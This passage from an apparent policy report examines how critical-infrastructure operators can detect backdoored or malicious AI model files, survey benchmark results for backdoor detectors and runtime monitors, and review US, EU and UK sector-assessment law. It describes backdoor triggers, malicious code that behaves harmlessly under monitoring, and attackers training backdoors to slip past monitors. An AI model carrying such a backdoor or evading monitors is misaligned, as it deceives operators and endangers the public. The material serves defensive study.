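That is about one file in 3,400, which is better evidence of how common malicious files are than the earlier counts. The rate is still uncertain because the researchers inspected only the flagged files and tested files only by loading them. They also excluded 12% of the files they collected because these needed extra software to run.

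A comparison on 334 files shows how much the available tools differ.

| Tool | Harmless files wrongly flagged or blocked | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 28.8% |
| PyTorch's parameters-only loader | 42.5% | 0% |
| PickleBall | 26.5% | 0% |
| Fickling | 42.5% | 0% |
| The researchers' own tool | 0% | 0% |

The perfect score in the last row depends on how the researchers defined "malicious". They relabelled 21 files, most of which only print a message, as harmless. With the original labels, their tool misses all 21, or 26% of the malicious files. The new labels are defensible, since printing a message harms nobody, but a cautious operator might still want to know that a model file contains a stranger's code.

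An operator without such a tool can open the file on an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that the operator can delete afterwards. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government did this with untrusted software from outside research teams. Each program had its own virtual machine, with no internet connection while it ran and no contact with other programs. An operator should also keep passwords and customer records off the machine.

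Malicious code might wait for a certain date, or act harmlessly when it detects monitoring. Digregorio and colleagues built no defence against these tactics, but they knew of no model file that used them. Isolation also cannot reveal a backdoor that only changes the model's answers, because producing a wrong forecast causes no unusual activity on the computer.

### Tests on the operator's own data

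The operator should next run the model on its own past cases, preferably ones the vendor has never seen. If the model makes no serious errors in n cases, the operator can be about 95% confident that its rate of serious errors on similar inputs is below 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 cases.

The words "similar inputs" are important. If a trigger appears in a share q of ordinary inputs, the chance that the test includes it at least once is

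1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If an operator tests a component on 3,000 past cases, a trigger found in one input in 1,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A secret phrase that no customer has ever typed won't appear, however many past cases the operator uses.

These tests are still the best way to find out whether a model is good enough for the job. An electricity company should test a forecasting model on data from its coldest evenings, when a bad forecast does the most harm. It should test the exact version it will install, including any compression, and keep the inputs and results so that it can repeat the test after every update.

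### Searching for backdoors

The largest public trial of backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme was announced in 2019, and its final report was published in January 2026. In each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its partners built clean and backdoored models. Research teams usually received some labelled examples, which a utility does not get from its attacker. The teams then submitted detectors for scoring on hidden models. The detectors were not given the hidden models' triggers, but the teams generally knew what kind of backdoor to expect.

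TrojAI came to rely on a score called AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

One approach is to check a model's weights for statistical anomalies without running the model. This is fast, and it worked best on small models when testers had other models to compare them with. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too faint to stand out.

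Trigger reconstruction, arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, works backwards from a wrong output to the trigger that could cause it. For an image model, a program searches for a small change δ such that f(x + δ, θ) gives the same wrong label for almost every picture x. A large enough change can fool any model, but if a patch the size of a sticker makes the model label nearly every road sign as a speed limit sign, someone may well have trained it to respond to that patch. The evidence is not conclusive, because clean models also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which can cause false alarms.

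Reese and colleagues list reconstruction results for 17 of the 24 detection rounds. The best AUC was at least 0.9 in 15 of those 17, but only 0.71 in a round on models that detect malicious network traffic.

Language models are harder to search for triggers because text consists of separate tokens, so a program cannot adjust it gradually as it can the colours in a picture. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. BAIT, a detector from TrojAI, searches for the malicious reply instead of the trigger. Once a model trained to give one fixed reply has the opening words, it tends to assign unusually high probability to the rest. BAIT averaged an AUC of 0.98 in its developers' tests, compared with 0.61 for five older methods, and scored 1.00 in a TrojAI round.

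Detectors can score worse when an attack's trigger is less reliable. Four detectors scored 1.00 on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time, but on 12 models with less reliable triggers, the worst result was close to guessing. The size of the effect varies. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers reduced the median score by less than 0.05. An attacker may not need a reliable trigger, because one that works 30% of the time has a 97% chance of working at least once in ten attempts.

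### Newer detectors and what they knew

Many detectors published in 2025 and 2026 examine a language model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes between input and output. They work very well when the researchers already know the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), for example, reports near-perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, but an operator who already knew the trigger would have little need for a detector. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites more useful experiments, in which simple detectors scored above 0.99 without examples of the trigger, although researchers had built the backdoored models for the purpose.

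Detection methods differ more on harder triggers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors based on a model's internal activity scored above 0.94 on a simple trigger, but two of them did little better than guessing on a trigger that depended on context. The paper's new method was almost perfect on that trigger. The older methods all did worse on a backdoor trained specifically to hide from such detectors.

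Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced a scanner that works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the malicious reply. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) explains that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples and can be made to repeat them. The scanner extracts this text, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by how much they disturb the model's outputs and internal activity. In tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 that had been backdoored to give a fixed malicious reply and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models backdoored to write insecure code, a more varied task.

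Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2% would take about 150 clean models without a false alarm.

Other detectors look for backdoors in adapters, small add-on files that adjust a base model. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tried 21 opening phrases, including the real trigger, on each of six adapters. The most effective phrase worked 2% of the time on a clean adapter and every time on the two adapters trained with 25 or 50 poisoned examples. Several phrases related to the trigger also worked on those two, so a tester who guessed something close might have found the backdoor. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) avoids guessing phrases by analysing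 only the weights, but it needs labelled examples and assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the detector.

A search can also give a useful lead without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". Its method ranked phrases about deployment highest among the candidate triggers, although none of them activated the backdoor.

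Triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028, remain difficult to reconstruct. Qin, Hua and colleagues specified the hidden behaviour in advance, which gave their methods a large advantage. The methods reconstructed triggers in toy examples but still failed in more realistic ones.

The most convincing tests let the attacker train the model to evade the detector. *Assimilation Matters* (2025) did this with models that process both images and text, and its detector still caught 97.5% of the backdoored models in one setting. Detectors tested only against attackers who don't know about them deserve less trust, especially if the likely attacker is a government that can read the published research.

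If a search finds a backdoor, replacing the model is safer than repairing it. TrojAI scored repairs by multiplying the share of the trigger's success rate they removed by the share of normal performance they kept. A repair that cut the trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and kept 90% of normal performance would score 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. One method scored above 0.9 on image models after its makers trained it on 288 networks, half of them backdoored. But Reese and colleagues still call complete removal an unsolved problem.

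### False alarms among 100,000 models

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when compromised models are rare. If 100 of 100,000 models are compromised, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones will flag 90 compromised models and 1,998 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

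The test raises 2,088 alarms, and only 90 of them, about 4%, are real. A pass cuts the chance that a model is compromised from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,800.

Running a second test on the flagged models helps if the two tests' errors are unrelated. With the same error rates, the second test would flag 81 of the 90 compromised models and about 40 of the 1,998 clean ones, so about two-thirds of the remaining alarms would be real. But it would miss nine compromised models that the first test caught. If both tests misclassified the same accidental shortcuts as triggers, many more false alarms would remain.

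For example, if a scanner with ModelScan's error rates were applied to the 77,974 Hugging Face files, it would find about 21 of the 23 known malicious files and raise roughly 9,900 false alarms. With the original labels, ModelScan's false alarm rate was 6.3%, which would still mean about 4,900 false alarms. The files in the comparison were not a random sample of the hub, so the true figure could be quite different.

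False alarms also affect which systems are worth searching for backdoors. Suppose a search costs $5,000 per model and investigating an alarm costs $20,000. With the error rates above, searches and investigations together cost about $5,400 per model on average and catch a compromise in 0.09% of models. If catching a compromise prevents all of its harm, the search pays for itself only where that harm would exceed about $6 million. If one model in 10,000 is compromised instead of one in 1,000, the threshold rises to about $60 million.

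Nobody knows what share of models are backdoored, so an operator cannot calculate its threshold. It can still start testing with the functions where exposure and possible harm are both high, such as a model that opens circuit breakers for a whole region. A program that drafts billing letters for a clerk to check would rarely justify the expense. Signatures, safe formats and isolated loading cost so little that they make sense for almost every downloaded model.

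### Comparing models and watching them in use

A vendor often starts from a public model and trains it further. The operator can ask for both versions and examine how the parameters changed. Reese and colleagues found backdoors much easier to detect when all the models came from one original known to be clean, because investigators could concentrate on the differences. Comparing versions does not help if the public model already had the backdoor.

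One way to look for a backdoor in a model is to compare its outputs with those of a second model that has a different base model and training data. Suppose a bank runs a second fraud model on the 10,000 payments it handles each day, and the two models disagree about 300. Staff could start with the payments that the main model passed and the second one flagged, since a backdoor that helps fraudsters would show up there. The comparison has to continue after installation, because the bank's past payments probably don't contain the input that triggers the backdoor.

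Some monitors check incoming inputs for triggers. STRIP, for example, lays other pictures over an incoming image and checks whether the model's label changes. The label should change as the original image becomes harder to see, so a label that stays the same suggests that a trigger is determining it.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) monitors a running language model by comparing its internal activity with a baseline from 200 clean examples. The paper tests this monitor against an attacker who has full knowledge of it and trains three backdoors to avoid it. When the attacker put moderate weight on hiding, the monitor caught every triggered input. When the attacker put more weight on hiding, about 16% of triggered inputs got past the monitor for one backdoor and no more than 4% for another. Hiding further would probably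 have stopped the backdoor from working reliably.

Monitoring helps only if the system can hold back a suspicious output or someone can respond in time. If staff read an alert the next morning, that may be soon enough for a maintenance forecast but too late for a chlorine pump.

### Testing a hosted model

Most of these tests need the model file. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Microsoft's scanner does not work on proprietary models because it has to read the files. An operator using a hosted model can test only its inputs and outputs, unless the supplier agrees to more.

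The simplest method is to keep a fixed set of questions with known answers and ask them every day. If a model normally gets 95% of 500 questions right, chance moves the total by about five, so a fall from 475 to 460 correct answers would be a strong sign that something had changed. The operator should mix these questions with its ordinary traffic, because a dishonest supplier that recognised the test could give good answers only to those questions. This method detects a general decline but will miss a backdoor unless one of the questions contains its trigger.

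*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) combines known-answer questions with a measure of how far each reply strays in meaning from a safe baseline. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, so all the errors were misses. If half the test cases were triggered, the method missed 15% of the triggered cases.

Operators may also be able to search a model for backdoors using only queries. BAIT's tests included three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's service for training customised versions. An operator would have to pay for the queries and might need the supplier's permission.

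A regulator could test a model provider by posing as a customer. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026), an authority orders models from a provider and checks them for backdoors by comparing them with its own set of models. The authority usually detected the backdoors even when the provider's attack differed from the one it had prepared for. This method is better suited to companies that train models to order than to companies that sell everyone access to the same large model.

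The operator can also ask the supplier to search for backdoors and share the results, including the false alarm rate and the kinds of attack the search covered. The supplier should promise to keep the tested version unchanged for a stated period, because the results may not apply to the next version.

### When testing cannot clear a component

No available test can rule out a backdoor. So even if a model passes every test, the operator should limit what it is allowed to do when a single output could cause serious harm, or when outsiders can give it text or images and nobody can trace its training data.

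The limits on a model depend on its job. A model that drafts replies to email from the public can work without permission to send them or open other files. A model that recommends a chlorine dose can pass its figure to a separate controller that enforces a maximum.

Limits work even if no one has guessed the attack correctly. The hypothetical demand forecaster had an exposure of 3.4 days, with 30% of its forecasts unchecked. Passing a test would make a compromise less likely but would not change the exposure. If the company compared more of the forecasts with independent forecasts, leaving only 10% unchecked, exposure would fall to 1.1 days.

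Staff will be tempted to relax the limits after the model has worked well for a year. That record is good evidence about its ordinary mistakes but provides little evidence about whether it has a backdoor.

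## Assessing a whole sector

An operator can't learn how many others depend on the same components by testing its own. Someone has to collect that information from many operators. The one attempt to cover every US critical infrastructure sector began in October 2023, when President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the lead agencies 90 days to report on the risks of AI in the sectors they oversee. They submitted 17 assessments, one for each of the 16 sectors and one for election infrastructure.

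### What the 17 assessments contained

GAO checked the assessments against six activities that it drew from federal guidance.

| Activity | Assessments that did it fully | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two left out details such as their sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Only one estimated likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
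| Identify protective measures | 16 | One named none |
| Match measures to risks | 0 | Seven did so in part, ten not at all |

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline, the speed at which AI was changing and the lack of data from their sectors. Most had also followed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) template that did not include likelihood, level of risk or which measures addressed which risks. Agencies also had trouble identifying which AI technology a specific system used, according to a GAO podcast about the review.

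A better template would let an agency write "unknown" for likelihood and still require it to describe exposure.

The assessments were unlikely to reveal dependence on shared suppliers. GAO's description of the template includes sections for the method, the uses of AI, the risks and the protective measures, but no question about who supplied the AI. An agency that thought of a poisoned base model could have included it as an attack on an AI system. But one agency could have written that power companies forecast demand with AI, and another that hospitals schedule staff with it, without either learning that the two products shared a base model.

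DHS guidelines of April 2024, which draw on the assessments, sort more than 150 beneficial uses of AI into ten categories, such as forecasting and event detection. GAO's summary of the guidelines lists supply chains both as something AI could help manage and among the protective measures. In August 2024, DHS revised the template to include risks that cross sectors, but an agency would need to know suppliers' names to assess those risks well.

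### The review that stopped the assessments

President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, days before the second round of assessments was due. In March he ordered a review of all critical infrastructure policies. *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts*, a note from the law firm Wiley, lists the 2024 memorandum that confirmed the 16 sectors among those policies and gives the deadline as 15 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that the new policy documents were still not available.

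DHS has told GAO that nobody can develop sector assessments until the review ends, so GAO's recommendation to fix the template remains open. DHS planned to issue the missing guidance by 31 March 2025, but as of July 2026 it expected to finish on 31 March 2027. The White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in late November, describes a coordinated effort now under way to protect infrastructure. An assessor should therefore check whether the pause on sector assessments still holds.

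Meanwhile, other sources of information have shrunk. In March 2025 DHS ended the legal framework under which agencies and companies had discussed infrastructure risks in confidence, although officials were reportedly considering a replacement in early 2026. *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA has also dropped six free assessments because of its workload. But a 2021 statute still requires each lead agency to assess the risks to its sector, so an agency arguably would not need a new executive order to ask about AI suppliers.

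### Five ways to find shared suppliers

| Instrument | What it reveals | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory supplier survey | Who supplies what across the sector | Staff time at every operator | Operators cannot report what they do not know |
| Register of critical suppliers | Vendors on which many operators depend | Constant updating | It goes stale or fills up with trivial entries |
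| Incident reporting | Compromises that someone noticed | Staff time in the middle of a crisis | A hidden fault produces no report |
| Inspection of vendors | How a vendor trains, stores and changes its models | Scarce specialists | A free download may have no vendor to inspect |
| Joint exercise or stress test | How long operators take to find and replace a component | Several days for many people | It covers only the scenario the organisers chose |

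The US Commerce Department can compel companies to answer surveys about industries that matter to national defence. In December 2024 it published the results of a survey on older types of computer chip. About half of the companies could not tell whether their products contained chips made in China. A survey about base models would probably get at least as many blank answers, but these would show which vendors to question next. The British survey of financial firms is a good model for the wording.

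Official lists of critical assets have a poor record in the United States. After an early database included sites such as petting zoos, Congress ordered a stricter one in 2007. By May 2021 it held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the most critical class, but CISA and others told GAO that the results were of little use, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some states had stopped nominating assets because of the cost, or because they lacked the expertise to work out what a failure would do. A supplier register is more likely to be useful if officials build it from contracts, as European financial supervisors do, rather than from nominations.

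In 2024 CISA proposed a rule requiring operators to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. It estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations and cost industry and government $2.6 billion over 11 years. Officials would learn a lot about ransomware from these reports but very little about backdoored models, because a backdoored model may never cause an incident that anyone recognises. Adding a field for the model and version involved would cost little and could help officials link odd failures in different sectors to the same model.

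US bank regulators have had the power to examine banks' technology vendors since 1962. In 2019 Federal Reserve examiners visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia. The Wall Street Journal reported that they could read certain documents on Amazon's laptops but could not take anything away. An inspector of a model developer would need much more access, including to training records and to the people who can change the weights.

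Financial supervisors have also run the closest thing to a stress test for corrupted models. In 2022 the Bank of England had firms work through a scenario in which someone had corrupted the data behind retail payments. In 2024 the European Central Bank told 109 banks to assume that their defences had failed and that an attack had damaged the databases of their main systems. All of them filled in a questionnaire, and 28 also had to carry out a real recovery and provide evidence of it.

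Organisers could open an exercise on models by announcing that one release of a popular base model has had a backdoor since March. Each operator would have a day to say whether it uses that release, including inside vendors' products. The organisers could then check a sample of the answers. This would measure the quality of a sector's inventories without touching live systems.

A survey should come first, because supervisors need to know which vendors matter before they can register or inspect them. The exercise is the best second step, because it is the only one of the five that measures how long a sector would take to respond. To estimate the time factor, t, in the exposure measure, an assessor also needs to know how long a fault goes unnoticed, which takes a surprise drill to measure.

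### European and British law

NIS2, the EU's main law on the cyber security of essential services, covers 18 sectors. It requires operators to manage risks from their direct suppliers. They must also send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These duties apply directly to cloud companies and data centres. The law does not list model development as a sector, so authorities would mostly regulate a company that only develops models indirectly, through its customers or its cloud host.

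NIS2 also lets European authorities assess a critical supply chain jointly. They did this for 5G networks in 2019, before the law existed. Each country assessed its own networks, and a joint report followed within months. But by June 2023, only ten of the 27 countries had used their powers to restrict high-risk 5G suppliers. A joint assessment of AI models could follow the same method, though countries might be just as reluctant to act on it.

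The AI Act directly requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty does not cover most of the developers whose models could end up in a waterworks.

Britain's current cybersecurity rules date from 2018 and cover energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would add data centres, managed service companies and businesses that control electricity load. It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers. The UK government gives the example of a company that serves water and energy operators from the same underlying systems. The two regulators would coordinate its designation. Separate sector assessments miss this kind of shared dependency. The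 government has left designated suppliers' duties to later regulations, so it is unclear what a model developer would have to disclose.

Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) describes reporting deadlines of 24 and 72 hours, like the EU's. Technology providers would also have to tell customers likely to have suffered from an incident. The rules would require reports even for some incidents that threatened a system's security without interrupting the service, so a vendor that discovers an altered model file may be able to report it before the file does any harm.

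The government has added powers to the bill as it has gone through Parliament. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reports that late amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. In October the AI minister, Narayan, announced a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents and said the country could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* (Telecompaper) reports that an amendment followed on 19 October to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that an October clause, apparently this amendment, would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

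The bill is not yet law. The House of Lords is due to consider it again on 7 December 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May expects it to pass in early 2027, with compliance deadlines probably in 2028 (*NCSC insights into what the CSRB means for the UK's critical suppliers*).

### Compulsion, central maps and new rules

Supporters of voluntary disclosure argue that companies speak more freely when a regulator cannot use their answers against them, and that lawyers write the answers to compulsory questions. They have a point about near misses and embarrassing mistakes, which no law can easily force into the open. For counting shared suppliers, however, a low response rate is ruinous. If a share r of operators answers, and a share p of those use a certain base model, then the true share in the sector lies somewhere between

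r × p and r × p + (1 − r).

If 30% of institutions answer a survey and 20% of those use the model, the share of the whole sector using it could be anywhere from 6% to 76%, depending on how many of the others use it. If 90% answer and the same proportion of them use it, the range is 18% to 28%.

US policy has moved both toward and away from mandatory requirements. The 2024 memorandum acknowledged that voluntary approaches had not worked well enough, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA in the Driver's Seat Over Critical Infrastructure*. The Congressional Research Service (2024) saw it as a break with a preference for voluntary partnership dating back to the Clinton administration. The Trump administration has since moved to hand much of the work to the states. A reasonable compromise would be to require operators to answer questions about their suppliers but bar regulators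 from using the answers to punish them. Operators could then admit when they don't know what is inside a product.

The dispute over a central map is harder to settle because both sides describe a real danger. Unless someone combines the lists in one place, nobody will notice that hospitals and power companies share a model. But an attacker who steals the combined map will learn exactly which model to compromise. In January 2024, hackers broke into the CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their weaknesses. CISA found no evidence that the hackers took the data, but it had to warn the plants that the data might have been stolen.

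Each regulator could keep its own detailed map and send a central office only the hash of each model file, the number of operators using it and the number of people they serve. For a hosted model, the regulator would have to send the supplier's name and the version instead of a hash. The central office could then see that three sectors rely on the same file without holding any operators' names. Someone who stole the central records could match the hashes to public models and learn which file was most popular, but not where it ran or what it controlled. That seems an acceptable risk for finding common-mode failures, provided that the detailed maps stay separate.

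Many officials would rather extend existing supply chain rules than write new ones for AI. Operators already know those rules, and a separate AI regime could require a utility to report the same vendor twice. The argument for new rules is that sector regulators have no authority over a company that develops models but sells nothing directly to operators. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making AI a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026) notes that choosing a lead agency could be difficult because the Commerce and Treasury departments already have large roles in AI policy.

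Extending existing rules seems sufficient for operators, who would need to answer a few more questions on forms they already fill in, but not for developers. Designating developers as a sector would give them a lead agency, but would not by itself require them to disclose anything.

Waiting also makes problems harder to fix. In *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) compare the adoption of AI to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats they still struggle with. They argue that fixes will become prohibitively expensive once AI is built into infrastructure. Their argument probably applies most to inventories, since a vendor can record which base model it used in minutes when it builds a product but may be unable to reconstruct that record five years later.

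### Sectors with almost no public evidence

For several US sectors, there seems to be no public record of which outside models operators use.

| Sector | What machine learning might do | Why so little is known |
|---|---|---|
| Food and agriculture | Aim weed sprayers, inspect food, predict orders | Millions of farms and many private companies, with few duties to report |
| Dams | Predict inflow, look for cracks | More than 90,000 dams with many kinds of owner |
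| Chemicals | Adjust processes, predict equipment faults | The federal security programme for high-risk plants lapsed in July 2023 |
| Emergency services | Transcribe, translate and sort calls | Thousands of local agencies that buy separately |

Commercial facilities and nuclear plants belong on the same list. A lack of evidence does not mean that these sectors use little machine learning or that they are safe. Food may be the most concentrated of the four sectors in the table. The 2021 ransomware attack on the meat company JBS stopped plants with about a fifth of US beef capacity. The published work on open-source farming software covers code packages, not the models that food companies run.

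All 17 assessments included a list of AI uses, so the government has one for each of these sectors. GAO did not name the sectors in its findings because the contents might be sensitive. Publishing the lists without the weaknesses would give outside researchers a starting point.

### A first year in one sector

Suppose a country has 400 emergency call centres and nobody knows which models they use. The regulator surveys the 50 largest, which serve 60% of the population, and a random sample of 75 from the other 350. If all 75 answer, the figures for smaller centres will be accurate to within about ten percentage points. At 30 hours per centre, the survey takes 3,750 hours, or a little over two years of one person's work. In the United States, an agency would first need approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, which can take months.

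The regulator asks each centre ten questions:

1. Which parts of your work would stop or slow down within a day if you switched off every product that uses machine learning?
2. Which products are these, including features that arrived in an update?
3. Who supplies each one, and which base model does it use, with the exact version and hash?
4. Where does it run, and in which cloud region?
5. Whose data trained or adjusted it, and who can change that data?
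6. Who can update it, and can you delay or refuse an update?
7. What share of its outputs does someone check against another source before acting?
8. When it last made a serious mistake, who noticed, and after how long?
9. How would you work without it, and when did you last practise?
10. Which of these answers did you check yourselves, and which came from the vendor?

Centres have three months to reply. The regulator then puts questions 3 to 6 to every vendor they name, and to those vendors' own suppliers, and compares the answers. If a vendor lists a base model that its customers didn't know about, the customers' inventories are incomplete. If two vendors name the same file, the regulator has found a shared component.

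Staff also visit 15 centres chosen at random to compare the answers with what is on the machines. If a fifth of all centres had sent in a seriously wrong list, the visits would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one. On the same visits, the visiting staff play recorded test calls, with no real callers involved, through a copy of the transcription system set to produce wrong but plausible street names. They time how long the centre's staff take to notice.

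In the ninth month, the regulator runs the exercise and names the most widely used transcription model as the compromised one. Vendors also take part, because many centres will have to ask them for information.

The public report gives the response rate, the share of the population whose calls depend on an outside model, a range for the base-model concentration score, and the times recorded in the test calls and the exercise. It also counts the "unknown" answers to each question, so that next year's survey can show whether inventories have improved. It leaves out the names of centres, models and versions, and merges any group of fewer than five centres with another group. Each centre privately receives its own results alongside the average, and the vendor of any widely shared model learns how many centres depend on it.
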